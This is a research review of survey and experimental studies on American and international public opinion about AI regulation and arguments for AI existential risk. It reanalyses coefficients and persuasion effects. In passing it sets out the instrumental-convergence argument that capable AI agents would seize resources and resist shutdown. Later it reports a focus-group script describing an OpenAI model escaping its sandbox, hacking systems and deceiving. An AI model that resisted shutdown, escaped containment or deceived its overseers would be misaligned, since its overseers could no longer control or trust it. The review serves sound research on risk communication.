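*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses answers that 1,099 American adults gave in the AIMS survey between May and July 2023. The researchers drew their hypotheses largely from studies of environmental and nuclear policy. They expected more support for regulation from people who trust the government or see AI as risky, and less from people who trust AI companies or AI itself. Because they used data that already existed, they could not preregister the analysis. They built each measure by averaging several answers:

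- Trust in government: how far people trust governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems, whether governments can effectively enforce rules on AI development, and whether they have the power to regulate it.
- Trust in AI companies: how far people trust the companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its versions.
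- Trust in AI: how far people trust chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.
- Perceived risk: whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and whether it may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations.

One measure of policy views was support for slowing AI through public campaigns and government regulation. The other was support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for slowing AI and 4.7 for the bans.

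The table shows standardised coefficients, which are in standard deviations rather than scale points. For example, one standard deviation more trust in government is associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI, with the other predictors held constant. Asterisks again mark statistically significant coefficients. All the models also control for demographics, politics and how often people encounter AI.

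| Predictor | Slowing AI, without risk | Bans, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23* | 0.20* | 0.16* | 0.12* |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27* | −0.11* | −0.14* | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37* | −0.39* | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Perceived risk | not included | not included | 0.49* | 0.59* |
| r² | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support for regulation. On their own, demographics, politics and contact with AI explain only 6 to 8 percent of the variance. Adding trust raises this to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raises it to 46 percent.

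Trust in AI companies no longer predicts views on bans once the model includes perceived risk. Distrust of the companies may lead people to see AI as more dangerous and therefore to want bans. But fear of AI could also lead people to distrust the companies that build it.

Part of the link between perceived risk and support for bans may also come from people who agree with whatever they read, a known problem in AIMS. Every question on both topics asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, so these people would score high on both. The measure of support for slowing AI includes one reversed question, which cancels some of this effect, and the coefficient for risk is lower there (0.49 compared with 0.59).

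People who encountered AI more often were less supportive of slowing it down (a coefficient of −0.16), but the difference disappeared when the model included trust. They seem to resist a slowdown because they trust AI more, and those who distrust it seem about as likely to want a slowdown as others who do.

### Do people who trust technology companies want more regulation?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* seems at first to contradict the AIMS results, in which people who trusted companies more tended to be less supportive of slowing AI. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Agreement that "AI requires regulation" averaged 5.3 out of 7, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. With other factors held constant, people with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher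 than people with low confidence.

The difference of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers call it not significant, although their table marks it with an asterisk. The link was clearer in a second analysis, which predicted only whether people agreed (5 or more out of 7). People with high confidence in technology companies had about 30 percent higher odds of agreeing. There may therefore be a weak positive link.

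The two studies probably do not conflict, because people can agree that AI requires regulation without supporting strict limits on it. Someone can trust drug companies and still want the state to test medicines. But slowing or banning AI would hurt the companies that build it, so people who trust them have a reason to object. The trust questions also differed. AIMS asked whether AI's creators put safety first and can control their products, while the later survey asked about confidence in technology companies in general, which may mostly reflect views of phones and online shopping.

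Comparing the simple correlations from the two surveys supports this reading. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

| Pair of answers | AIMS, United States, 2023 | Seven countries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk and trust in companies | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Trust in government and trust in companies | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Perceived risk and support for regulation | 0.60 (slowing AI) | 0.11 ("AI requires regulation") |
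| Trust in companies and support for regulation | −0.41 (slowing AI) | 0.04 ("AI requires regulation") |

The first two rows, which relate risk and trust to each other, are almost the same in both surveys. Only the rows about regulation differ, which suggests that the policy question explains the difference, not the country or the year. However, the questions about risk also differed, since the later survey asked people to place AI on a scale from opportunity to risk. Nobody appears to have asked the same people both policy questions.

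In the seven countries, people who saw AI as more of a risk still scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it as more of an opportunity. People who chose the middle of the scale scored lowest, 0.21 points below the opportunity group. A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so this dip in the middle makes the link between perceived risk and support look weaker than it is.

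The education results also hint that the two surveys measured different things. In the seven countries, highly educated people scored 0.66 points higher than people with little education, a gap as large as the one between worried and optimistic people. In AIMS, education predicted neither support for slowing AI nor support for bans. Educated people may commonly believe that a powerful technology needs rules, whether or not AI frightens them.

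### Which rules people choose

The same researchers also used a conjoint experiment to test which kinds of rules people prefer. In these survey experiments, people choose between two packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

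The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5 percent level.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Written by firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22* | −5* | +3* |
| Germany | +21* | −6* | +4* |
| United States | +17* | −3* | 0 |
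| South Africa | +14* | +3 | +7* |
| Brazil | +9* | +3* | +5* |
| India | +3 | −2 | +5* |
| China | +1 | −10* | −4* |
| All seven | +13* | −3* | +3* |

The positive figures for firms in Brazil and South Africa show that people there were slightly more likely to choose a proposal if firms would write the rules; they do not measure trust. People with high confidence in technology companies still leaned slightly towards government rules, but less than others did, which agrees with the AIMS results.

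The aim of the rules mattered about four times as much as who would write them. If the public mainly saw AI as a weapon of companies, we would expect people to care a great deal about whether companies write their own rules. That view may be less common than polls on distrust suggest. But many people also distrust governments, and may see little difference between the two.

People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety to innovation more strongly than optimists did. The two groups differed much less on who should write the rules and whether the rules should be national or international. Perceived risk therefore seems to affect what people want rules to achieve more than who they want to write them.

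Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. The researchers' estimates imply a rating of about 4.5 for the least popular proposal, in which technology firms write national rules to promote innovation, and about 4.8 for the most popular, in which governments agree on international rules to protect people. Both ratings are above the midpoint of 4, so a poll in which most people "support regulation" may include many who would accept rules that restrict nobody. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them barely changed the results.

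### Fear and strictness in Germany

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a different method to study how fear might lead to a view on regulation. They analysed a telephone survey that the German government commissioned in June 2023, with a probability sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over. The survey covered fears, hopes, voting intention and views on the European Union's planned AI law, but not trust in companies or government.

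Cremaschi and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. For example, a network might have an arrow from the season to rain and another from rain to wet pavements. The season affects the pavement only through rain, so anyone who knows that it rained learns nothing more about the pavement from knowing the season. In a regression the researcher chooses the outcome and the predictors, whereas here software searches for the arrows that best fit all the answers without using too many. The researchers repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples of the data to find the arrows that kept appearing. They ruled out some arrows in advance, so that the network could not show opinions about AI affecting a person's age or voting intention.

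In the network, the fear that AI will become uncontrollable leads to a view on whether the EU's rules are strict enough, which leads to a view on whether there should be legal requirements for AI at all. The table shows the probabilities along this chain for the people who most feared losing control and the people who feared it least.

| View of the EU rules | Share among the most fearful (%) | Share among the least fearful (%) | Support legal requirements (%) |
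|---|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 47.8 | 16.5 | 93.4 |
| Appropriate | 35.3 | 54.6 | 92.2 |
| Too strict | 8.8 | 19.6 | 72.9 |
| Don't know | 8.2 | 9.3 | 87.6 |

Support for legal requirements is about 91 percent among the most fearful, calculated by multiplying each share in the first column by the support in the last column and adding the results (0.478 × 93.4 + 0.353 × 92.2 + 0.088 × 72.9 + 0.082 × 87.6). The same calculation gives about 88 percent for the least fearful. The most fearful are nearly three times as likely to want stricter rules, but only about three points more likely to want any legal requirements, because nine in ten Germans want them. Such high overall support may also be why perceived risk predicts support for bans in AIMS so much better than it predicts agreement that AI requires regulation.

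Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7 percent of the variance in views on the EU's rules. That figure cannot be an ordinary r². In their table, the share of people who say the rules are "not strict enough" ranges from 14 to 48 percent depending on how much they fear losing control, which explains about 9 percent of the variance in that answer.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt the middle link of the chain, the perceived strictness of the EU's rules. About 77 percent of respondents had not heard of the rules, yet only 8 percent answered "don't know" when asked how strict they were. Many must have been expressing a general feeling about AI, so it isn't surprising that their fears predict their answers. The first effect in the chain could also run the other way, since a person who thinks the authorities are doing too little might come to fear losing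 control as a result.

### Values and party

Some people's views on regulation may come from values they held before they had heard much about AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, well before ChatGPT. They measured four values: individualism (people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (wealth and power should be more equal), a general dislike of risk, and techno-scepticism. They used a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together, to predict whether people thought AI would benefit them or society, and whether they wanted AI to be used, to be carefully managed, and to be regulated by the government.

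The full model had an r² of 0.20 for support for government regulation. This fell to 0.08 without the links from values to opinions about AI, but only to 0.19 without the links from perceived benefit to support. Whether people expected to benefit from AI predicted their support for its use well, but predicted their support for regulation only weakly. City residents and people with higher incomes or analytical jobs expected more benefit and wanted more regulation. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit and wanted less government regulation.

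This fits the polls in which daily users of AI want more rules. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students on an AI course, most of whom had worked in computing or engineering. The students liked AI far more than the public did but supported government regulation just as much.

Conservatives were less supportive of regulation in that 2021 survey. In AIMS two years later, political orientation did not predict support for slowing AI. Conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans, but this difference disappeared when the model included perceived risk. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also found a shift among conservatives, using surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and again a year later. The table shows the percentage who agreed that the government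 should regulate AI.

| Group | 2022, before ChatGPT (524 officials) | 2023, after ChatGPT (504 officials) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75 | 84 |
| Republicans | 43 | 68 |
| All officials | 56 | 74 |

Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, but the difference between the increases was not statistically significant. Each round had different respondents, so some of the change could be due to who took part.

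The Democratic and Republican officials surveyed expected mostly similar harms from AI, including more surveillance and misinformation, but disagreed about nearly every policy. Perceived risk therefore cannot explain much of the gap between the parties. Trust in government might, since a Republican can fear AI and also doubt that a federal agency would help, but the survey did not measure trust.

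The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023. Their expectations about specific effects, such as those on jobs and surveillance, did not change significantly. This suggests that general unease about AI did more to raise support for regulation than any particular new fear.

The officials broadly resemble the public. Most wanted regulation in 2023, and most expected AI to do serious harm. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Party made more difference to their support for regulation than political orientation did in AIMS. However, the officials were asked specifically about government regulation, which is likely to divide the parties, while the AIMS measure also covered public campaigns. In October 2026, the University of Southern California's poll, which asked the public whether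 the government was doing enough, found an 18-point gap between the parties, close to the 16-point gap among officials in 2023.

About 70 percent of the officials were men, most were over 60, and 57 percent were Republicans. Hatz and colleagues found that 80 percent of officials supported stricter data privacy rules and 72 percent supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but 58 percent opposed a universal basic income. Concern about harm from AI does not seem to make officials favour every policy meant to address it.

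### Reading one row of a coefficient table

The AIMS study concludes that people who trust the government are more in favour of regulation, but this is true only in a particular sense, as the different figures for trust in government show. The study also repeated its analysis using a single question on how far people trusted governments instead of the three-question average. The table gives the results for support for slowing AI.

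| How the figure was calculated | Three-question average | Single question on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Simple correlation | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Coefficient, with trust in companies and AI held constant | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Coefficient, with perceived risk held constant too | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The simple correlations are negative, meaning that people who trust the government are slightly less keen than average to slow AI down. These people also tend to trust companies, and people who trust companies tend to oppose a slowdown. The coefficients are positive because the regression compares people who trust companies equally.

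With only two predictors, the calculation is short. The correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI is −0.05, the correlation between trust in companies and support is −0.41, and the correlation between the two kinds of trust is 0.50. The standardised coefficient for trust in government is then:

(−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21

This is close to the published 0.23, which also controls for trust in AI and demographics. The coefficient describes only people who trust the government more than their trust in companies would predict. These figures give no reason to expect more support for slowing AI if Americans came to trust all institutions more, including both government and companies.

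The two columns differ because two of the three questions in the average ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, not whether governments deserve trust. People who think a rule would work have a good reason to support it, and that belief probably accounts for much of the larger coefficient. The single question is flawed too, because it asks people to rate governments as one of the parts of AI systems, and some may have been thinking of AI that governments use.

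The standardised coefficient of 0.49 for perceived risk is easier to judge in points on the original scales. Perceived risk and support for slowing AI were both measured from 1 to 7, with standard deviations of 1.62 and 1.56 points. For two otherwise similar people who differ by 1.62 points on perceived risk, the model therefore predicts a difference of 0.49 × 1.56 ≈ 0.76 points in support. Dividing the coefficient by its published t-statistic of 18.37 gives a standard error of about 0.027 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.54. For the link between trust in companies and support for bans, the same steps give an interval from −0.02 to 0.12, which includes zero, so it is unclear whether any link remains.

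One published table probably has two numbers copied into the wrong row. In the model of support for slowing AI that includes perceived risk, how often people come across AI has a coefficient of 0.16 and a t-statistic of 5.53, identical to the values for trust in government. The repeated analysis gives a coefficient of −0.03, which is not significant. Readers who miss the error might conclude that people who come across AI more often are more likely to support slowing it.

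### What the same people would need to answer

None of the five studies identified which picture of AI each respondent held, so their coefficients cannot show whether people who see AI as a successor want bans and people who see it as a weapon of companies want taxes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues came closest. Their measure of techno-scepticism includes a statement resembling the company picture, that new technologies are more about profit than better lives, and one resembling the successor picture, that technology has become dangerous and unmanageable. Both statements are about technology in general, and the researchers averaged them with other answers, but anyone with the data could separate them and test whether they predict different views on regulation.

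A better study would ask people to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." and also to rate how well each of the five pictures describes AI. The ratings are needed because few people choose some of the pictures as metaphors. Only 4 percent of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to a child, so a sample the size of AIMS would include only about 44 people who chose that one. Participants would then answer separate questions about each route to harm, about trust in labs, in government and in AI itself, and about policies that fit different pictures, such as a pause, a tax on AI profits or a rule that a human must decide. Interviewing them again a year later would show whether people who changed their picture of AI also changed their views on policy.

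## How people respond to technical arguments about AI risk

In the AIMS data, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI, so an argument that raises people's estimate of the danger might also change their views on policy. Several researchers have tested such arguments on the public. Most of these tests were small or had no comparison group, and the better ones found modest effects.

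### The argument in four steps

The main technical argument does not require AI to have feelings or to hate anyone. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by a research group that studies the future of AI, calls it the argument from "competent non-aligned agents". It goes roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems that are agents, meaning that they pursue goals on their own.
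2. Nobody will work out how to give these agents goals compatible with human welfare.
3. The agents will be highly capable, so they will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. AI will therefore control most of the future and steer it away from what is good for people.

Step 3 is the least obvious. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, even one that seems unrelated to power, such as raising a shop's sales. A system also cannot reach its goal after someone switches it off. A capable agent would therefore tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

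AI Impacts also lists counterarguments. AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans. Power takes many forms, so the more competent side may not always win. The argument also seems to apply to corporations, which are more capable than any individual and have not ended humanity.

Nobody appears to have taken members of the public through the steps one at a time, so the next table is inferred from the five pictures of AI and contains no data.

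| People who see AI as... | Where they would probably object | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | Step 1, AI will have goals | A program only follows its user's instructions |
| a child | Step 2, the goals will be bad | Good parents would bring it up well |
| a killer robot | Step 3, AI will gain power | Software without a body can't overpower anyone |
| a weapon of companies | Step 4, AI will be in control | The owners will be in control |
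| a successor | Nowhere, or only at the end of step 4 | Some would say that the outcome is good |

People who see AI as a weapon of companies could accept the first three steps because they expect its owners to choose harmful goals, not because they expect misalignment. A pollster who asked only whether future AI will have harmful goals would count them as convinced.

### Why people disagree about extinction

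The best collection of the public's objections comes from 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific about the Center for AI Safety's statement and had them explain their answers. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed by theme, and an explanation could fall under more than one. The last column of the table is again inferred from the answers that Rethink Priorities quotes.

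| Theme | Share of those who disagreed (%) | Picture it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0 | None |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 | None |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 | None |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8 | Tool |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 | Sometimes tool |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0 | Tool |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9 | Killer robot or successor, rejected as fiction |
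| AI has no body | 0.6 | Killer robot |

The themes of control and incapability match the tool picture's objection to step 1. One person wrote that AI "will only do as programed", and another didn't see why people couldn't just shut the computer off. Together the two themes account for at most 14 percent of those who disagreed, or about 4 percent of everyone surveyed. Some of these people thought AI could not be dangerous without consciousness or emotions, although the technical argument doesn't depend on either.

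Most of the others did not object to a step in the argument. Many rejected the statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad"). Such a person might still support laws on AI. Others saw no need to worry about AI because it isn't dangerous now. One remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. That answer was more persuasive in 2023, when people were still comparing AI to Siri, than it would be now.

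These answers are limited evidence of folk theories. The statement contains no argument, so the answers don't show how people respond to one. Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to resemble the population, and it warns that people may invent reasons for a view they hold on other grounds.

### Ten arguments and a control

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace and Young call the project a "casual little survey" without careful analysis or error checking.

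In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24 percent (the starting median was 11 percent). If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors, so the arguments may have had a small effect or none.

In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change. People often lowered their estimates even when they said they found the argument fairly compelling. The sample was very small, but a split of 21 to 7 would be unlikely by chance. Estimates rose overall in the rounds without counterarguments, and Grace and Young concluded that the counterarguments had caused the fall. People who hear the case for AI risk in a newspaper or a debate will usually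 hear the other side too, so the version with counterarguments is closer to real life.

An eleventh text served as a control for the ten arguments. It was framed as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising risk estimates, yet people found it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. How compelling people find an argument is therefore poor evidence that it has changed their minds.

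The three arguments that raised estimates most were about human activity getting out of hand:

- People whom AI makes far more powerful may choose a future that most others would consider catastrophic.
- AI may speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people.
- Events may move too fast for humans to make meaningful choices.

The argument from competent non-aligned agents came next, along with two similar ones. In one, AI is like a second intelligent species, and in the other, people hand over most decisions to AI because it makes better decisions. This order is consistent with the Quinnipiac finding that Americans worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. But only about 45 people read each argument, so a few different answers could change the order.

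The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often cite it. The text gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and one reader suggested in a comment on the post that people who started well above 5 percent may have moved towards it. The argument could lower estimates in this way even if people found it convincing. Another reader, in the discussion of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, said they did not know what "substantially disempowered" meant and would have struggled to answer.

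The results also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range. People using the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People using buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Young thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem acceptable. An average rise of 1.3 points is small compared with these differences, which come from the answer format.

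### A talk at Harvard

Listening to an argument for an hour might change a person's mind more than reading a paragraph. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's views in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

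About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them answered surveys both before and after it. They estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The table breaks down these changes by how much people said they had known beforehand, leaving out the one person who had heard nothing at all.

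| Heard of the arguments before | People | Raised estimate (%) | Lowered estimate (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates changed most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. But people reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and someone whose estimate had just jumped may have felt they had known little. The fall in experts' estimates comes from two people.

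This audience became more worried even after hearing counterarguments, unlike the readers in the AI Impacts survey. Soares was there to answer the counterarguments, which may explain the difference. Another reader of the AI Impacts post had suggested following each counterargument with a reply for this reason. Nobody has compared the effects of counterarguments with and without replies.

The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than others. The two organisers evaluated their own event without a comparison group, and they acknowledge that listeners may have felt pressure to report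 more concern. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention, so it is not comparable with most polls.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

The largest reported effect comes from a study that asked people directly whether their views had changed. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. Eighty came from Prolific and 20 were friends and family. After an average of three minutes with the survey, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and 81 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

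These figures are probably much too high. Wilson did not ask for people's views before they read, and had no comparison group. People chose from five answers, three of which were degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned". People who are asked whether a warning they just read had an impact can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear. In the AI Impacts survey, which asked for an estimate before and after, 65 percent of people gave the same answer both times.

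Comparing the four texts avoids some of these problems, since all four had the same flaws. A story about humans gradually losing control raised concern the most, by an average of 1.88 on a scale where 3 meant "much more concerned". Expert opinion scored 1.52 and an analogy about superintelligence 1.36. The text closest to the technical argument, which explained that AI interprets goals literally and seeks power to achieve them, scored lowest at 1.24. The differences were not statistically significant. Wilson nevertheless believes, partly from conversations with friends and family, that people who dismiss the risks do so because they don't understand them.

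### Fear, hope and a control group

A randomised experiment with 1,200 Americans gives a better idea of how reading about AI risk affects people. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the experiment, which was done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. A control group read none.

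The frightening article raised perceived risk most. It increased the share of people who rated the existential risk "extremely high" from 2 percent to 9 percent, and cut the share who rated it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though not significantly higher than among readers of the others. Readers of the hopeful article also thought that regulation would work better and found the article more credible. The frightening article raised support most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

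People who become more afraid of AI do not necessarily become more supportive of every measure. In the AIMS data, too, belief that governments can regulate AI seemed to matter separately from fear of AI. The experiment used only one article for each tone, so something other than emotion could have produced the differences. Johanna also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

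### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs. If they are right, a persuasive argument about misalignment could weaken support for rules on those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

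In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. In the 2024 experiments, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on views of present harms was inconsistent. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but this result just missed significance after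 correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such fall, and the change of +0.11 could easily be due to chance. In all its groups, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

There is fairly strong evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individual readers, at least for a few headlines. This tells us little about what newspapers cover or legislators discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects political agendas and research funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the critics' claim that such talk increases hype and investment, arguing that the release of ChatGPT may have increased both investment and worry about extinction.

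### Making the danger concrete

People can find an argument alarming and still not act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI could move people to act, for example by signing a petition. It tested 18 messages on six themes. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children were also very effective. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

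The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message could come last and still persuade people on its own. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They did not test any of these explanations.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 give some support to the explanation about experience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports participants' reactions to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a sealed test environment), hacked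 others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had thought implausible now seemed real, and participants began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001*.

The incident illustrates the argument's early steps, so people did not need to accept from reasoning alone that AI might act against its makers' wishes. However, Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time, including an open acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it published no figures for the effect. The July groups supported all six policies in the script, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may not need to be convinced of the technical argument to support measures like these.

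### Experts who have not heard the argument

If people reject the argument because they have never properly heard it, experts who know it should be more worried about AI than experts who don't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, and found two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off and that others overstate catastrophic risk. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. In the first camp, at least, seeing AI as a tool goes together with rejecting step 1 of the argument.

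Many of the experts did not know the argument's vocabulary. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) People who knew the safety literature were less likely to hold the tool view:

- Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off. Among the rest, 41 percent did.
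- Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent agreed that future AI will be a tool without goals. Among the rest, 41 percent did.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5 percent of the variance).

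Selection could produce the same pattern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers and learn the terms. About 9 percent of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. They knew the terms because of their work, and they agreed much less than academics that the risks are overstated (1.57 compared with 3.27 on a five-point scale). A small group that differs so much in both familiarity and opinion can create a correlation even if familiarity makes no difference to anyone else's views. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted answered, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to do so.

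Before the talk, people in the Harvard audience who knew the arguments well did not give significantly higher estimates of AI risk than people who knew them slightly. This is also a reason to doubt that ignorance of the arguments fully explains scepticism. But everyone in the audience had chosen to attend, so sceptics who knew little may not have come.

Field also randomly assigned participants one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, including a passage on alignment by computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the readings had no clear effect. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews and may resist changing them. Another explanation is that the sample was too small to detect anything but a large difference between the texts, since only 87 people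 got past the readings, or about 22 per text. Participants also spent only a few minutes on an excerpt, whereas safety researchers have spent years on the subject. Randomly offering some machine learning students a full course on AI safety, and surveying all of them a year later, would better show whether learning about the subject raises concern or whether people who are already concerned choose to learn about it.

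## Attempts to change how the public thinks about AI

Some organisations want to change people's basic assumptions about AI rather than give them another argument. The FrameWorks Institute has tried this in the United States, and the research firm Diffusion has worked on it in Britain. Both publish advice for campaigners along with their results.

### Five habits of thought

Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, report two-hour interviews that the FrameWorks Institute held with 25 Americans about AI in policing, child welfare and health care. The researchers had first asked 11 experts and advocates what the public ought to understand. They then identified five habits of thought that hindered that understanding.

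1. People use "AI" for any impressive new technology. They think of Alexa or a Fitbit watch but overlook Google's search engine and the software that picks their news.
2. People do not know how predictive algorithms work. They say that data is "fed" in and that the machine "spits out" an answer. Many think of prediction as a kind of seeing, either through cameras or into the future. One person suggested implanting chips in children at risk of abuse so that social workers could watch over them.
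3. People see AI as a replacement for humans and rarely picture the two working together. Those who think of intelligence as stored information expect AI to win. Those who think of it as feeling and creativity find the idea absurd, and one compared robots caring for children to "a dress made of water".
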